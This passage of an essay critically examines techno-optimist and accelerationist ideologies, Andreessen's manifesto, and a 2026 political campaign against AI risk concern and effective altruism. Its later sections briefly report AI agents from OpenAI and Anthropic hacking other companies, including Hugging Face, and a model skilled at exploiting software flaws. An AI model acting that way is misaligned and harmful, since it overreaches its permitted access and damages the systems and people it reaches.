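It is harder to say how many people held the Californian Ideology. Barbrook and Cameron quote *Wired*, a handful of gurus and some politicians, which shows what the virtual class could read but much less about what it believed. Even so, critics of the industry have used the phrase as a buzzword for almost thirty years, as Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023) note in *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology*, where they ask what exactly it means.

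### Golumbia on cyberlibertarianism

The American scholar David Golumbia, who died in 2023, criticized a narrower target. His book *Cyberlibertarianism* (2024) defines its subject as the belief that democratic governments cannot, or should not, oversee digital technology. A 2026 essay in Compact magazine on six books about the technology industry sets out his argument. His definition makes it easier to attribute the belief to someone, since a reader can check whether a speech or a legal brief expresses it.

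Golumbia was less interested in open libertarians, such as the investor Peter Thiel, than in people who wouldn't call themselves right-wing. Early this century, many left-wing organisers celebrated digital tools as a route to better democracy. American law also came to treat computer code as constitutionally protected speech, which makes it hard for a government to regulate what companies do with code. Golumbia thought talk of freedom and human rights concealed the real objective, which was to free a few people from rules that protect everyone else.

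The word "objective" is risky here because it suggests intent. Someone who defends encryption because she fears the police may well help companies avoid regulation, even if she doesn't want to. Golumbia's case is stronger as a claim about the function of his subjects' politics than about their aims.

Compact observes that the industry's leaders now tend to ask for light regulation on grounds of national security, arguing that China will otherwise race ahead. In making this argument, they treat the state as a partner and customer, which is nearly the opposite of what *Wired* was printing in 1995.

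### Nick Land and accelerationism

Barbrook and Cameron complained in passing that European academics were imitating the Californian Extropians, and cited in a footnote Virtual Futures '95, a conference at the University of Warwick. Warwick was home to the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a small and eccentric group around the philosophers Sadie Plant and Nick Land. Modern accelerationism comes largely from that group.

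The group started from French philosophers of the years after 1968, especially Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who described capitalism as a force that dissolves customs, institutions and identities. They had wondered whether revolutionaries should push this process further instead of resisting it. Land adopted their account of the process but not the revolutionary aim. He argued that technology and capital form a loop in which profit pays for better machines, better machines bring more profit, and the whole arrangement grows more intelligent. In his view, humans started the loop, but it doesn't particularly depend on them. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land adds that people should expect to be too slow to deal with the loop coherently, because it speeds up while they are still deciding what to do.

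Others developed accelerationism differently. The cultural critic Mark Fisher, who had also been at Warwick, stayed on the left, and in the 2010s a group of left accelerationists wanted to free automation from capitalism. White supremacist terrorists also use the term, but for a different project of provoking the collapse of society.

Land moved to the far right. His essay series "The Dark Enlightenment" (2012) built on the ideas of the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wrote as Mencius Moldbug and wanted to replace democracy with something like corporate dictatorship. Land agreed that democracy and freedom were incompatible, and preferred small states run as businesses, which dissatisfied residents could leave. *Effective obfuscation*, in the newsletter Citation Needed, points out that he has advocated eugenics and what he calls "hyper-racism".

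Triple Ampersand (2025) quotes Land saying that his writing up to the mid-2000s belongs to "another life". So when a critic says that someone in Silicon Valley takes after Land, it matters whether the critic means his earlier or later writing, because a person can believe that markets process information like a mind and still support elections.

### How e/acc gets from thermodynamics to a duty

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in May 2022 with a tweet by "Beff Jezos", whom *Forbes* later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's 2024 essay for The New Atlantis, describes how a few engineers at large technology companies held late-night conversations on Twitter during the pandemic, under pseudonyms, about how unambitious their employers had become. The movement's name was a jab at effective altruism, which its founders wanted to oppose,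 although Torres places both movements in the TESCREAL bundle.

Jezos published the theory as a set of quick notes, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more of that energy and turn it into entropy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this *dissipative adaptation*. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures containing matter of this kind.
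2. Life is such matter, and evolution is a special case of the same process. Intelligence is a faster version, because a creature that recognises patterns can find resources sooner.
3. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources. Capitalism directs resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence. (A footnote credits Land with this idea.)
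4. Adaptation needs variety. By a theorem of the statistician R. A. Fisher, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Regulation suppresses variety, and regulators can't model anything as complicated as an economy.
5. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe", help the process along and let markets work out what to do with AI.

The physics in step 1 starts from a real result. For a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T, the probability of a process compared with that of the same process running backwards is

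P(forward) / P(reverse) = e<sup>Q/kT</sup>

where Q is the heat released and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that gives off a lot of heat is very unlikely to undo itself, which is why broken cups don't reassemble. But the formula compares a process with its own reverse. Ranking different futures takes more, including how easily the system can reach each of them. England knew this. A reader's comment on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay about the physics behind e/acc, quotes his 2015 warning that the principle should seem "too simple an idea to be true". He added that rare cases which dissipate much less energy than average can upset the calculation.

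Even if the physics were sound, the duty wouldn't follow from it. A forest fire turns free energy into entropy much faster than a forest does, but nobody in e/acc supports forest fires. Jezos avoids this result by replacing "entropy" with "utility". In step 1 he claims that the universe favours matter that converts energy into entropy, but by step 5 he claims that it favours civilisations that convert energy into utility, which is worth having. This substitution moves the argument from "is" to "ought". Jezos makes the same move again when he proposes to follow the universe's "will", since someone who accepted every equation could still ask why we should help. One reader replied under the notes with a story about a doctor who won't treat your mother's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil.

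An e/acc thread on Twitter tried to answer the objection by defining what ought to be as what is probable, a confusion it describes as deliberate. It then argues that the values that survive are those that help their holders grow. That may be true, but successful values can still be bad.

Mother Jones describes fans of e/acc as believing that rapid, profit-driven innovation is both morally good and inevitable. If it is inevitable, there is little need for a movement to promote it. Supporters could reply that people still affect its speed, but they would then have to explain why sooner is better, and thermodynamics gives no reason to think so.

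Steps 3 and 4 are stronger without the physics. What remains is an old argument for markets, familiar from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that many people trying different things will discover more than a planner can. The argument is serious, but it has a weak point when applied to AI. Variety helps a population by letting the failures die out, so the argument assumes that everyone else survives them.

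*Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* argues that critics are wrong when they say Jezos doesn't care whether anything conscious exists in the future. He has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", but he wants consciousness to spread to the stars. He isn't worried about intelligent machines with no inner life because he predicts that conscious ones will outcompete them, though he offers little evidence for this.

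### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is the best-known statement of industry AI optimism. It consists mainly of short sentences beginning "We believe" and contains almost no thermodynamics. Andreessen argues that economies grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving technology. Because populations are starting to shrink and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can keep growth going. He also thinks "everything good is downstream of growth", which makes advancing technology close to a moral duty.

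On markets, Andreessen borrows Hayek's point that a central planner can never know what buyers and sellers know. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create while the other 98% goes to society, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of fifty to one. He also argues that technology raises wages by making workers more productive, and that there will always be jobs because human wants are infinite.

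Andreessen describes AI as a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics. He infers that slowing AI down causes deaths, and that these deaths are a form of murder. But he counts only the deaths that delay would cause. If haste could also kill people, through a failed medical system or something larger, then some delays would save lives, and whether a particular delay does so is an empirical question.

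Andreessen writes that "we have enemies", which he says are bad ideas and not bad people. His list includes "existential risk", "sustainability", "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management" and the Precautionary Principle. He describes these as parts of a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation and says many of them derive from communism. The list groups Yudkowsky's concerns with Gebru's, although both would object to being put on the same side. It also includes central planning, monopolies, cartels, regulatory capture and credentialed experts who, in his view, play God with other people's lives.

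Andreessen also claims that people believe these things because they suffer from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's word for the festering resentment of the weak, which is "causing them to hold mistaken values". This is an ideology critique that attributes hidden motives to people without evidence that they have them. Resentment might lead someone to worry about AI, but so might something they read about it.

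The manifesto ends with 56 "patron saints", offered in place of references. They are a mixed company.

| Kind of saint | Examples |
|---|---|
| Economists and economic historians | Adam Smith, Friedrich Hayek, Milton Friedman, Paul Romer, Brad DeLong |
| Scientists and engineers | Ada Lovelace, John von Neumann, Richard Feynman, Doug Engelbart |
| Promoters of digital culture | Stewart Brand, Kevin Kelly, Louis Rossetto, George Gilder |
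| Philosophers | Friedrich Nietzsche, Bertrand Russell, Nick Land |
| Founders of e/acc | @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord |
| Harder to classify | Andy Warhol, the Futurist poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, and John Galt, a character in a novel by Ayn Rand |

Rossetto co-founded *Wired*, and Kelly was the executive editor whom Barbrook and Cameron had criticised for equating the market's invisible hand with Darwinian evolution. The manifesto's descent from the Californian Ideology is therefore unusually well documented, by Andreessen himself. *A new Silicon Valley manifesto reveals the bleak dangerous philosophy*, in The Conversation, places him in the tradition of Brand and Kelly, and *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?* compares reading the manifesto to finding out that everyone has decided it's 1993 again.

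### Political readings of the manifesto

Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disputes Andreessen's claim that techno-optimism is a material philosophy and not a political one. The manifesto's own text is enough to show that it is political. Andreessen opposes a universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals", and he blames environmental ruin on socialism. The text shows almost as clearly that the manifesto is utopian. Andreessen says he holds the "Constrained Vision" of the economist Thomas Sowell, which takes people as they are and expects trade-offs, but he also says that more technology can solve any material problem.

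Ezra Klein, a columnist for the *New York Times*, called the politics of Andreessen's manifesto reactionary futurism, a wish to combine future technology with the virtues and hierarchies of an older world. He cites its talk of conquerors and "technological supermen", its contempt for experts, and the people Andreessen lists as its patron saints. Asparouhova names Klein among the most prominent advocates of "abundance", a movement to clear obstacles to building and innovation, so his criticism does not come from hostility to technology.

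Vice's *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a Saint in Unhinged Manifesto* concentrated on Marinetti, who co-wrote the Italian Fascists' manifesto of 1919. Andreessen's list has 56 names, including Bertrand Russell, a socialist who campaigned for nuclear disarmament, so Marinetti's inclusion alone would be poor evidence of fascist sympathies. But Andreessen also paraphrases Marinetti's *Futurist Manifesto* in the body of his own, changing "poetry" to "technology" in Marinetti's call for poetry to be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown. The borrowing shows a taste for the Futurists' aggression but not for their kind of government, which would be hard to reconcile with Andreessen's praise of liberal democracies and his statement that technology doesn't care about anyone's ethnicity.

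Jacobin's *Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" Is Just Old-School Reactionary Elitism* (2024) argues that the manifesto repackages the ideas of the old right, and names Nietzsche and Hayek as the sources. The manifesto does draw on both. Andreessen quotes Nietzsche at length on the "Last Man", the contented creature who no longer strives for anything, and that passage is elitist. Hayek's argument is, if anything, anti-elitist, because it holds that knowledge lies with ordinary buyers and sellers rather than with the people at the top.

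The Atlantic (2024) makes a broader charge of authoritarianism against the industry and relies on different evidence. It quotes leaked messages in which Mark Zuckerberg, in Facebook's earliest days, mocked the users who had trusted him with their information, and it reports his early motto, "Company over country". Private messages are better evidence of attitude than a manifesto because they aren't written to impress the public, but one young man wrote these about twenty years ago.

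### Becker and the books of 2026

Most of these readings don't address whether the promised future could happen. Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, makes that his main subject in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that the visions popular among technology billionaires, such as superintelligence, cities on Mars and endless growth, are scientifically implausible and give those who hold them an excuse to ignore present problems and ordinary limits. Much as Torres does, he treats hopeful and fearful believers in superintelligence as closely related. He draws on interviews as well as physics and biology. Mars, for instance, has toxic soil, too little gravity and hardly any protection from radiation.

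Andreessen's own numbers show what this kind of check can do. He wants to raise everyone to "our" energy consumption and then multiply it by 1,000. An American uses about ten kilowatts on average, day and night. For eight billion people that makes

8 × 10<sup>9</sup> people × 10<sup>4</sup> watts × 1,000 = 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts,

which is nearly half of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Almost all of that energy would end up as heat. With the 50 billion people Andreessen also hopes for, the total would be around three times the sunlight. He could answer that by then many of them will live on other planets, which brings us back to the soil of Mars.

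Several recent books focus more on Silicon Valley's power than on its predictions. The most successful is Gil Durán's *The Nerd Reich* (2026), which is still on the *New York Times* bestseller list, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'*. In a passage quoted by China Heritage's *Contra Trump*, Durán describes his work as largely a survey of what technology billionaires have been reading and thinking. Tanguay, in a piece also titled *The Nerd Reich*, summarises the line of influence that Durán traces. In 1997 two investment writers published *The Sovereign Individual*, which predicted that the internet would make nations obsolete and free a gifted elite from taxes. Thiel embraced the book, and his patronage helped Yarvin's proposals for a corporate dictatorship reach a wider public. The investor Balaji Srinivasan then reworked both sources into a plan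 for privately run "network states".

The lineage is solid, since its members read, funded and cited one another, but it is weaker as an account of Silicon Valley. Barrett (2026), in *Thinking About the 'Tech Fascists' and What to Do About Them*, remarks that the book is mostly about Thiel. A review in Compact objects that Durán calls Thiel the power behind Trump's throne even though Thiel stayed out of the 2024 campaign. More damagingly, the review points out that *The Sovereign Individual* predicted that large states would break up, yet Thiel himself wrote in 2020 that the biggest development since its publication had been the rise of China, a very large state. He added that "AI is communist", meaning that it favours central control, which makes it doubtful that he sees AI as an escape from government.

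In *Muskism* (2026), the historian Quinn Slobodian and the writer Tarnoff study what Elon Musk does, from his childhood in apartheid South Africa to his factories and government contracts. Publishers Weekly quotes their summary of what he sells, "sovereignty through technology", the promise that governments and individuals will be safe in a dangerous world if they rely on his rockets, satellites and software. Jacobin's *Elon Musk Represents the Right's New Reactionary Modernism* (2026) uses an older term for this outlook, "reactionary modernism". Business records are hard to fake, and Musk's are evidence against calling him a libertarian. He has made the state his customer and never tried to escape it, and it increasingly depends on him.

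Jacob Silverman's *Gilded Rage* (2025) treats money as the main cause of Big Tech's political shift. Silverman argues that near-zero interest rates after the financial crisis brought a surge of cash into venture capital, and that when rates rose the industry needed government favours to survive. Walker (2026), in *The shifting politics of Big Tech*, finds the book's account compelling and lists cultural grievances and cryptocurrency among the other causes.

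The timing supports Silverman's explanation over any based on ideas alone. *The Sovereign Individual* came out in 1997, but by Compact's account, 80% of technology chief executives donated to Hillary Clinton's side in 2016, so if the ideology was there all along, something else must have changed. Kremers (2026), in *Warum Rainer Mühlhoffs KI-Faschismus-These nicht überzeugt*, makes a similar criticism from the left of a German bestseller about "AI fascism". He argues that grouping cyberlibertarians with followers of Yarvin and Land doesn't explain why the technology elite is moving right. Andreessen's explanation is that the Democrats changed. In a *New York Times* interview, which the blog post *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms* quotes with some disbelief, he says that young people turned on capitalism and became "some version of radical Marxist".

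These books mostly try to explain why rich men supported Donald Trump, which is a different question from why those men, or the many engineers who didn't support him, expect AI to do so much good.

### The case for the optimists

A simple reason to be optimistic about technology is that it has worked before. Andreessen opens with a passage by the writer Marian Tupy, who observes that a person from ancient Sumer would have recognised most of the tools and work of Norman England. Then, from the eighteenth century, living standards rose sharply. Average life expectancy worldwide was around 30 in 1800 and is now over 70. Andreessen's examples include vaccines, electric light and the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops that ended famine in much of Asia. This record is enough to make someone a techno-optimist without any influence from Marinetti.

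The record is excellent evidence for Andreessen's belief that technology can make people better off. It's weaker evidence for his belief in leaving technology to the market, because governments and charities paid for much of the Green Revolution and for most mass vaccination. Barbrook and Cameron made the same point about the internet. Nordhaus's 2% is an average over past innovations, so it is little evidence of whether the next one will be safe. But critics should use ideology to explain only the optimism that the record doesn't already explain.

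Asparouhova defends e/acc on other grounds. She thinks that Silicon Valley lost confidence after 2016, when the public began to blame it for Donald Trump's election, rising rents and loneliness. Before then it had suffered from what Thiel calls "indefinite optimism", the belief that the future will be better without any idea of how. She recalls a programmer who taught a homeless man to code and helped him build an app, though the man was still homeless two years later. After the backlash, she argues, some technologists became more practical and began to work on housing, clean energy and scientific funding, with more respect for people who knew those subjects. She sees e/acc as a reflection of that renewed purpose, though she concedes that it has no real programme of its own.

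Jezos told listeners in 2023 that engineers at large companies had learned to hate themselves, and that he had thought, "let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". Critics can cite this as a very clear statement of the ideology's function. But a belief that raises its holders' morale may still be true, and Jezos was open about his purpose.

The founders also deny being careless about danger. Bayeslord, another founder, asked people to stop saying that e/acc opposes work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). He considers that work valuable "reliability engineering". An informal Twitter poll of supporters split roughly evenly between left and right. Such a poll is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that e/acc began as a far-right movement.

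Members of e/acc are not simply followers of Land, either. Asparouhova puts Land's and Yarvin's readers in a separate faction, which grew into the New Right. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), by a writer whose early thinking was shaped by the Warwick group's work, objects that e/acc has removed the revolutionary sentiment from accelerationism entirely. Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land but says "It serves us", whereas for Land the machine serves nobody. *The no-human future* (2026) draws the same contrast between "tech bros", who see accelerationism as a weapon they can use, and Land, who glimpsed "something much darker". Jezos falls somewhere between these positions. He credits Land and doesn't mind whether the future is biological, but he expects it to be conscious and flourishing.

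Andreessen was still discussing e/acc's thermodynamic roots in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025). In January 2026, his firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a discussion first broadcast in 2023.

In her essay, Asparouhova also offers three possible explanations for why so many technologists had become afraid of AI. The large laboratories might want regulation that keeps out competitors, engineers might like turning social problems into mathematics, or people in an industry whose boom had just ended might find it comforting that the industry was important enough to regulate. She doesn't test these explanations, and none of them is about whether AI is dangerous.

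## The attack on AI risk concern from industry and the US government

Marc Andreessen explains the same fear less charitably. In June 2023, four months before his manifesto, he published "Why AI Will Save the World" through his investment firm, a16z. In it, he predicts that AI will improve almost everything people care about, and asks why so many of them are afraid of it. The essay already contains much of what investors and the US government have since said against AI risk concern.

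### Baptists, bootleggers and cultists

Andreessen starts from the history of moral panics over new technologies, including electric light, cars, radio and the internet. He concedes that many new technologies did have bad results, so a panic doesn't prove that the worry is unfounded. But he argues that a panic gives an opportunity to people who want new laws, and he uses a theory from economics to explain who they are.

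Andreessen calls people who spread a panic out of conviction "Baptists" and those who take advantage of it "Bootleggers" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The names come from the US ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which Baptists supported because they thought drink was wicked, and which bootleggers gained from by selling drink illegally. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, and by his account the same banks are now much larger. He expects AI regulation to end the same way, with a cartel of big companies safe from competition.

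The Baptists-and-bootleggers theory is a good account of how well-meant laws go wrong. Andreessen admits that it applies "even when the Baptists are right", so it can't be used to judge whether they are. He also stretches the theory by counting anyone who receives a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" as a probable bootlegger. By that test, epidemiologists who are paid to warn about epidemics are probable bootleggers too, and so are investors in AI companies who promote optimism about AI, such as Andreessen.

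Andreessen agrees that attacking people's motives isn't enough, and he also argues about AI itself. He calls the fear a "category error" because AI is code that people own and control, and it no more wants to kill anyone than a toaster does. But the usual worry is that machines will pursue the wrong objective, which they can do without being alive, as a chess program pursues checkmate. He also makes a fair complaint, unrelated to ideology, that the doomers don't say what evidence would prove them wrong or how anyone would know that danger was near.

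He turns to motives anyway because, he says, the doomers' position is so extreme. He suggests that people who build AI while warning about it may be boasting, and quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who said of Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". He says others are "paid to be doomers". He also says AI risk has become a cult, of the kind he thinks California is justly famous for. As evidence, he quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a fundamental transformation of society is coming, and inserts AI in square brackets throughout.

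The definition fits well, partly because Andreessen added the text in brackets. One of his additions lists "AI utopia" among the transformations that cultists expect, and his own essay more or less predicts a utopia. In the same month, Torres described the hopes and fears around AI as a secular religion and counted Andreessen among the believers.

### Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, another investor, was Donald Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026 and still advises him. In November 2025 he went further than Andreessen and argued that one movement had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes his reasoning, which starts from a map by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, of hundreds of think tanks, non-profits and other groups that promote strict regulation of advanced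 AI or a moratorium. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, who have given over $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI, and concludes that the movement is "top down" and not grassroots. Sacks adds a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. He attributes the difference to "propaganda money".

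The map is evidence that the funding is concentrated, but the poll doesn't show what effect the funding had. China and the United States differ in many ways besides their number of effective altruists. To isolate the campaign's effect, Sacks would need evidence such as polls of Americans from before and after it, or a comparison of people who saw its messages with people who didn't. According to Fortune (2026), he also told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that optimism about AI is much lower in Western countries generally. Pessimism across so many countries is harder to attribute to a handful of donors.

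The timing also fits poorly with the charge of propaganda. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the donors concentrated on elite institutions for a decade and only recently began paying for social media videos. One advocacy group, ControlAI, sponsored an episode of the YouTube programme *SciShow* that drew 1.8 million views. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, spoke of a "massive awareness gap with the public", which would not be expected after a successful propaganda campaign. Weiss-Blatt's own newsletter, as quoted in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, says that years of "human extinction" narratives "failed to resonate with the public".

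Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a prominent blog on effective altruism, made a similar point to Roytburg. He said most people's worries about AI are about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. He added that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

The Inquirer's reporting supports the narrower claim that the donors funded the training of people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Effective altruists had reached the people who write policy, whatever their effect on public opinion.

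### From safeguards to "hoax"

Trump's officials began his second term by dismissing concern about AI risk. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". At Davos, Sacks called AI pessimism a "self-inflicted injury" in the race with China.

In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration changed course. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, attributes the change to the company's new model, Mythos. Mythos was so good at exploiting software flaws that the government considered it a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from about 50 companies to 120. It also discussed a formal government review of new models before release, although Trump had revoked Joe Biden's order on safety testing on his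 first day back in office. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models. In June Trump issued his own AI order.

These officials came to share one part of AI risk concern, the worry about cyberattacks, because they had seen what a model could do. Their example shows that people can reach some of the same worries without adopting effective altruism, though it doesn't vindicate fears of extinction.

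Warnings about AI then became more prominent. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post with over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed.

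According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Sacks and his fellow podcast hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming elections. On Monday 14 September, Trump posted that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Basu notes that Trump put fear of AI in the same class as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments.

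ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also reports that Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The question is awkward for his allies. Vance had suggested that AI companies wanted regulation to crush their competitors, and Sacks had accused them of "regulatory capture". Both accusations assume that the companies would profit from regulation. If it would ruin them instead, their leaders are more likely to be sincere in asking for it.

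That week the Defense Department identified the alleged conspiracy as effective altruism, posting "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael spoke of a "deep-rooted ideology". Forlini reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026), published on 17 September, described an online effort that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

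That weekend Trump surprised his own advisers by announcing an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force of his first term, according to *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that by 4 October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance among its members. The campaign doesn't seem to have calmed anyone, since Forlini finds that hostility to AI grew after it began.

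### A small movement with unusual morals

A memo that circulated in the White House in late September makes a more serious argument than the posts do. An outside political adviser to Trump wrote it, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living".

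The word "over" is unfair, because effective altruists who hold such views generally think that a foreigner's suffering matters as much as a citizen's, and that an animal's or a future person's suffering matters too. But many voters would reject that as well, and the movement doesn't resemble the electorate. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of members leaned left, about two-thirds were men, and the average age was 32.

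Effective altruism's influence is much greater than its size. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quotes reporting on grants for AI risk research from Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, to the think tank RAND. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was a prominent effective altruist who had overseen technology and national security policy in the Biden White House. Members of the movement don't deny having influence. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes Nadav Brandes, a geneticist attending an effective altruism conference in New York, as saying that "without those pioneers" nobody would take AI safety very seriously even now.

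The last step in the argument is that if the United States slows down and China doesn't, China may take the lead, and the world may get dangerous AI anyway. A person who gives great weight to future generations might accept that possibility to make a small risk slightly smaller, but a person who gives them less weight might refuse, and in a democracy may reasonably ask why the first person is advising the government. This argument doesn't depend on claiming that AI risk concern is a hoax or a cult, or that the public has been deceived.

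The argument works if the risk is small, but it largely fails if Hubinger's odds are right, because a one-in-ten chance of extinction within a decade threatens people alive today, including Americans and their families. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The passengers could object without holding any particular philosophy, but they would want to know where the number came from, which is a question of evidence that the moral premises of effective altruism don't settle.

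On China, Altman answered that competitive pressure couldn't justify recklessness, and asked the government to help with international coordination. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that China is catching up but denies that American regulation is the reason. His denial concerns past regulation, whereas the administration is mainly worried about rules that Congress might still pass. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus suggests that the United States consider working with China instead of competing with it. A joint slowdown would remove the disadvantage of slowing down alone, if China agreed to it and each side could check that the other was complying.

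### How effective altruists answered

Many replied that the government had described only part of the movement. "It would be false to say EA is AI safety," Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told a reporter in a story carried by eNCA. He pointed out that global health and development have received much more of the movement's money for years. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* instead emphasises that in 2016, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours declared extinction-level risk from AI the world's most pressing problem. Both accounts can be true, since a movement can give more of its money to global health while steering its ambitious graduates to AI companies.

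In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Abi Olvera (2026) says that the movement's "loudest minority" has come to represent all of it, and that many members, even some who work on AI safety, don't believe AI will kill us all.

Anthropic's leaders dispute the effective altruist label. The memo calls their connections to effective altruism "the Anthropic knot" and names Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, as builders of the network. Curi and Caputo quote Daniela saying in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." She is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading effective altruist who works at Anthropic, and Scribner cites *Time*'s finding that the company's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement. These ties are real, but his sister's marriage and the company's investors are poor evidence of Dario Amodei's views on shrimp.

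The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire effective altruism, gave the most combative reply. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, cites an estimate that the movement's donations will save more than 340,000 lives, and contrasts this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. This strongly defends the movement's character but has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. He also says that most people familiar with the movement's ideas support them, but those people may well have sought the ideas out.

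Singer's argument about AI is more relevant. He writes that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that recent hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents have proved them right. A correct forecast earns a forecaster some trust, but AI failing to do what people want is far from AI causing human extinction, and Singer says he isn't a doomer.

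### The same target from left and right

*Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) called effective altruism "a dangerous cult" four days after Trump's posts. In October, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argued from the left that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. The White House memo makes a different accusation, that effective altruists serve foreigners and shrimp.

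The two sides also rely on different claims. Gebru and Torres focus much of their critique on lineage. The critics in industry and government hardly use it, since Andreessen says only that the movement resembles apocalyptic sects. These critics rely on attribution when they list the movement's strange beliefs, on function when they talk about bootleggers, and most of all on influence. They also say outright that the concern is false, as Trump did with the word "hoax", whereas Gebru and Torres would oppose building AGI whether or not it could cause extinction.

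Gebru and Torres think that the ideology drives companies to race towards AGI, while Sacks thinks that it could make the United States lose the race. They therefore disagree about whether there would be less of a race or more of one if effective altruism had never existed. Open Philanthropy gave money to OpenAI in 2017 and has also paid for years of research on keeping AI under control, so it may have both intensified the race and slowed it.

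## Do the people criticised hold the beliefs attributed to them?

The adviser who wrote the White House memo and Émile Torres both describe effective altruists by their strangest beliefs. The adviser says they put shrimp before families, and Torres says they look forward to a posthuman species. Some effective altruists do work on the welfare of shrimp, and some do hope for posthumans, but these may be different people, and most may do neither. Critics of industry AI optimism risk a similar error when they conclude from Marc Andreessen's manifesto that founders in general think like him.

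### Premises and creeds

In an essay for *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan concedes that the TESCREAL label has a use. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Yet Brennan finds that both men assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will get very strange very soon, that AI is among the technologies that matter most, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars.

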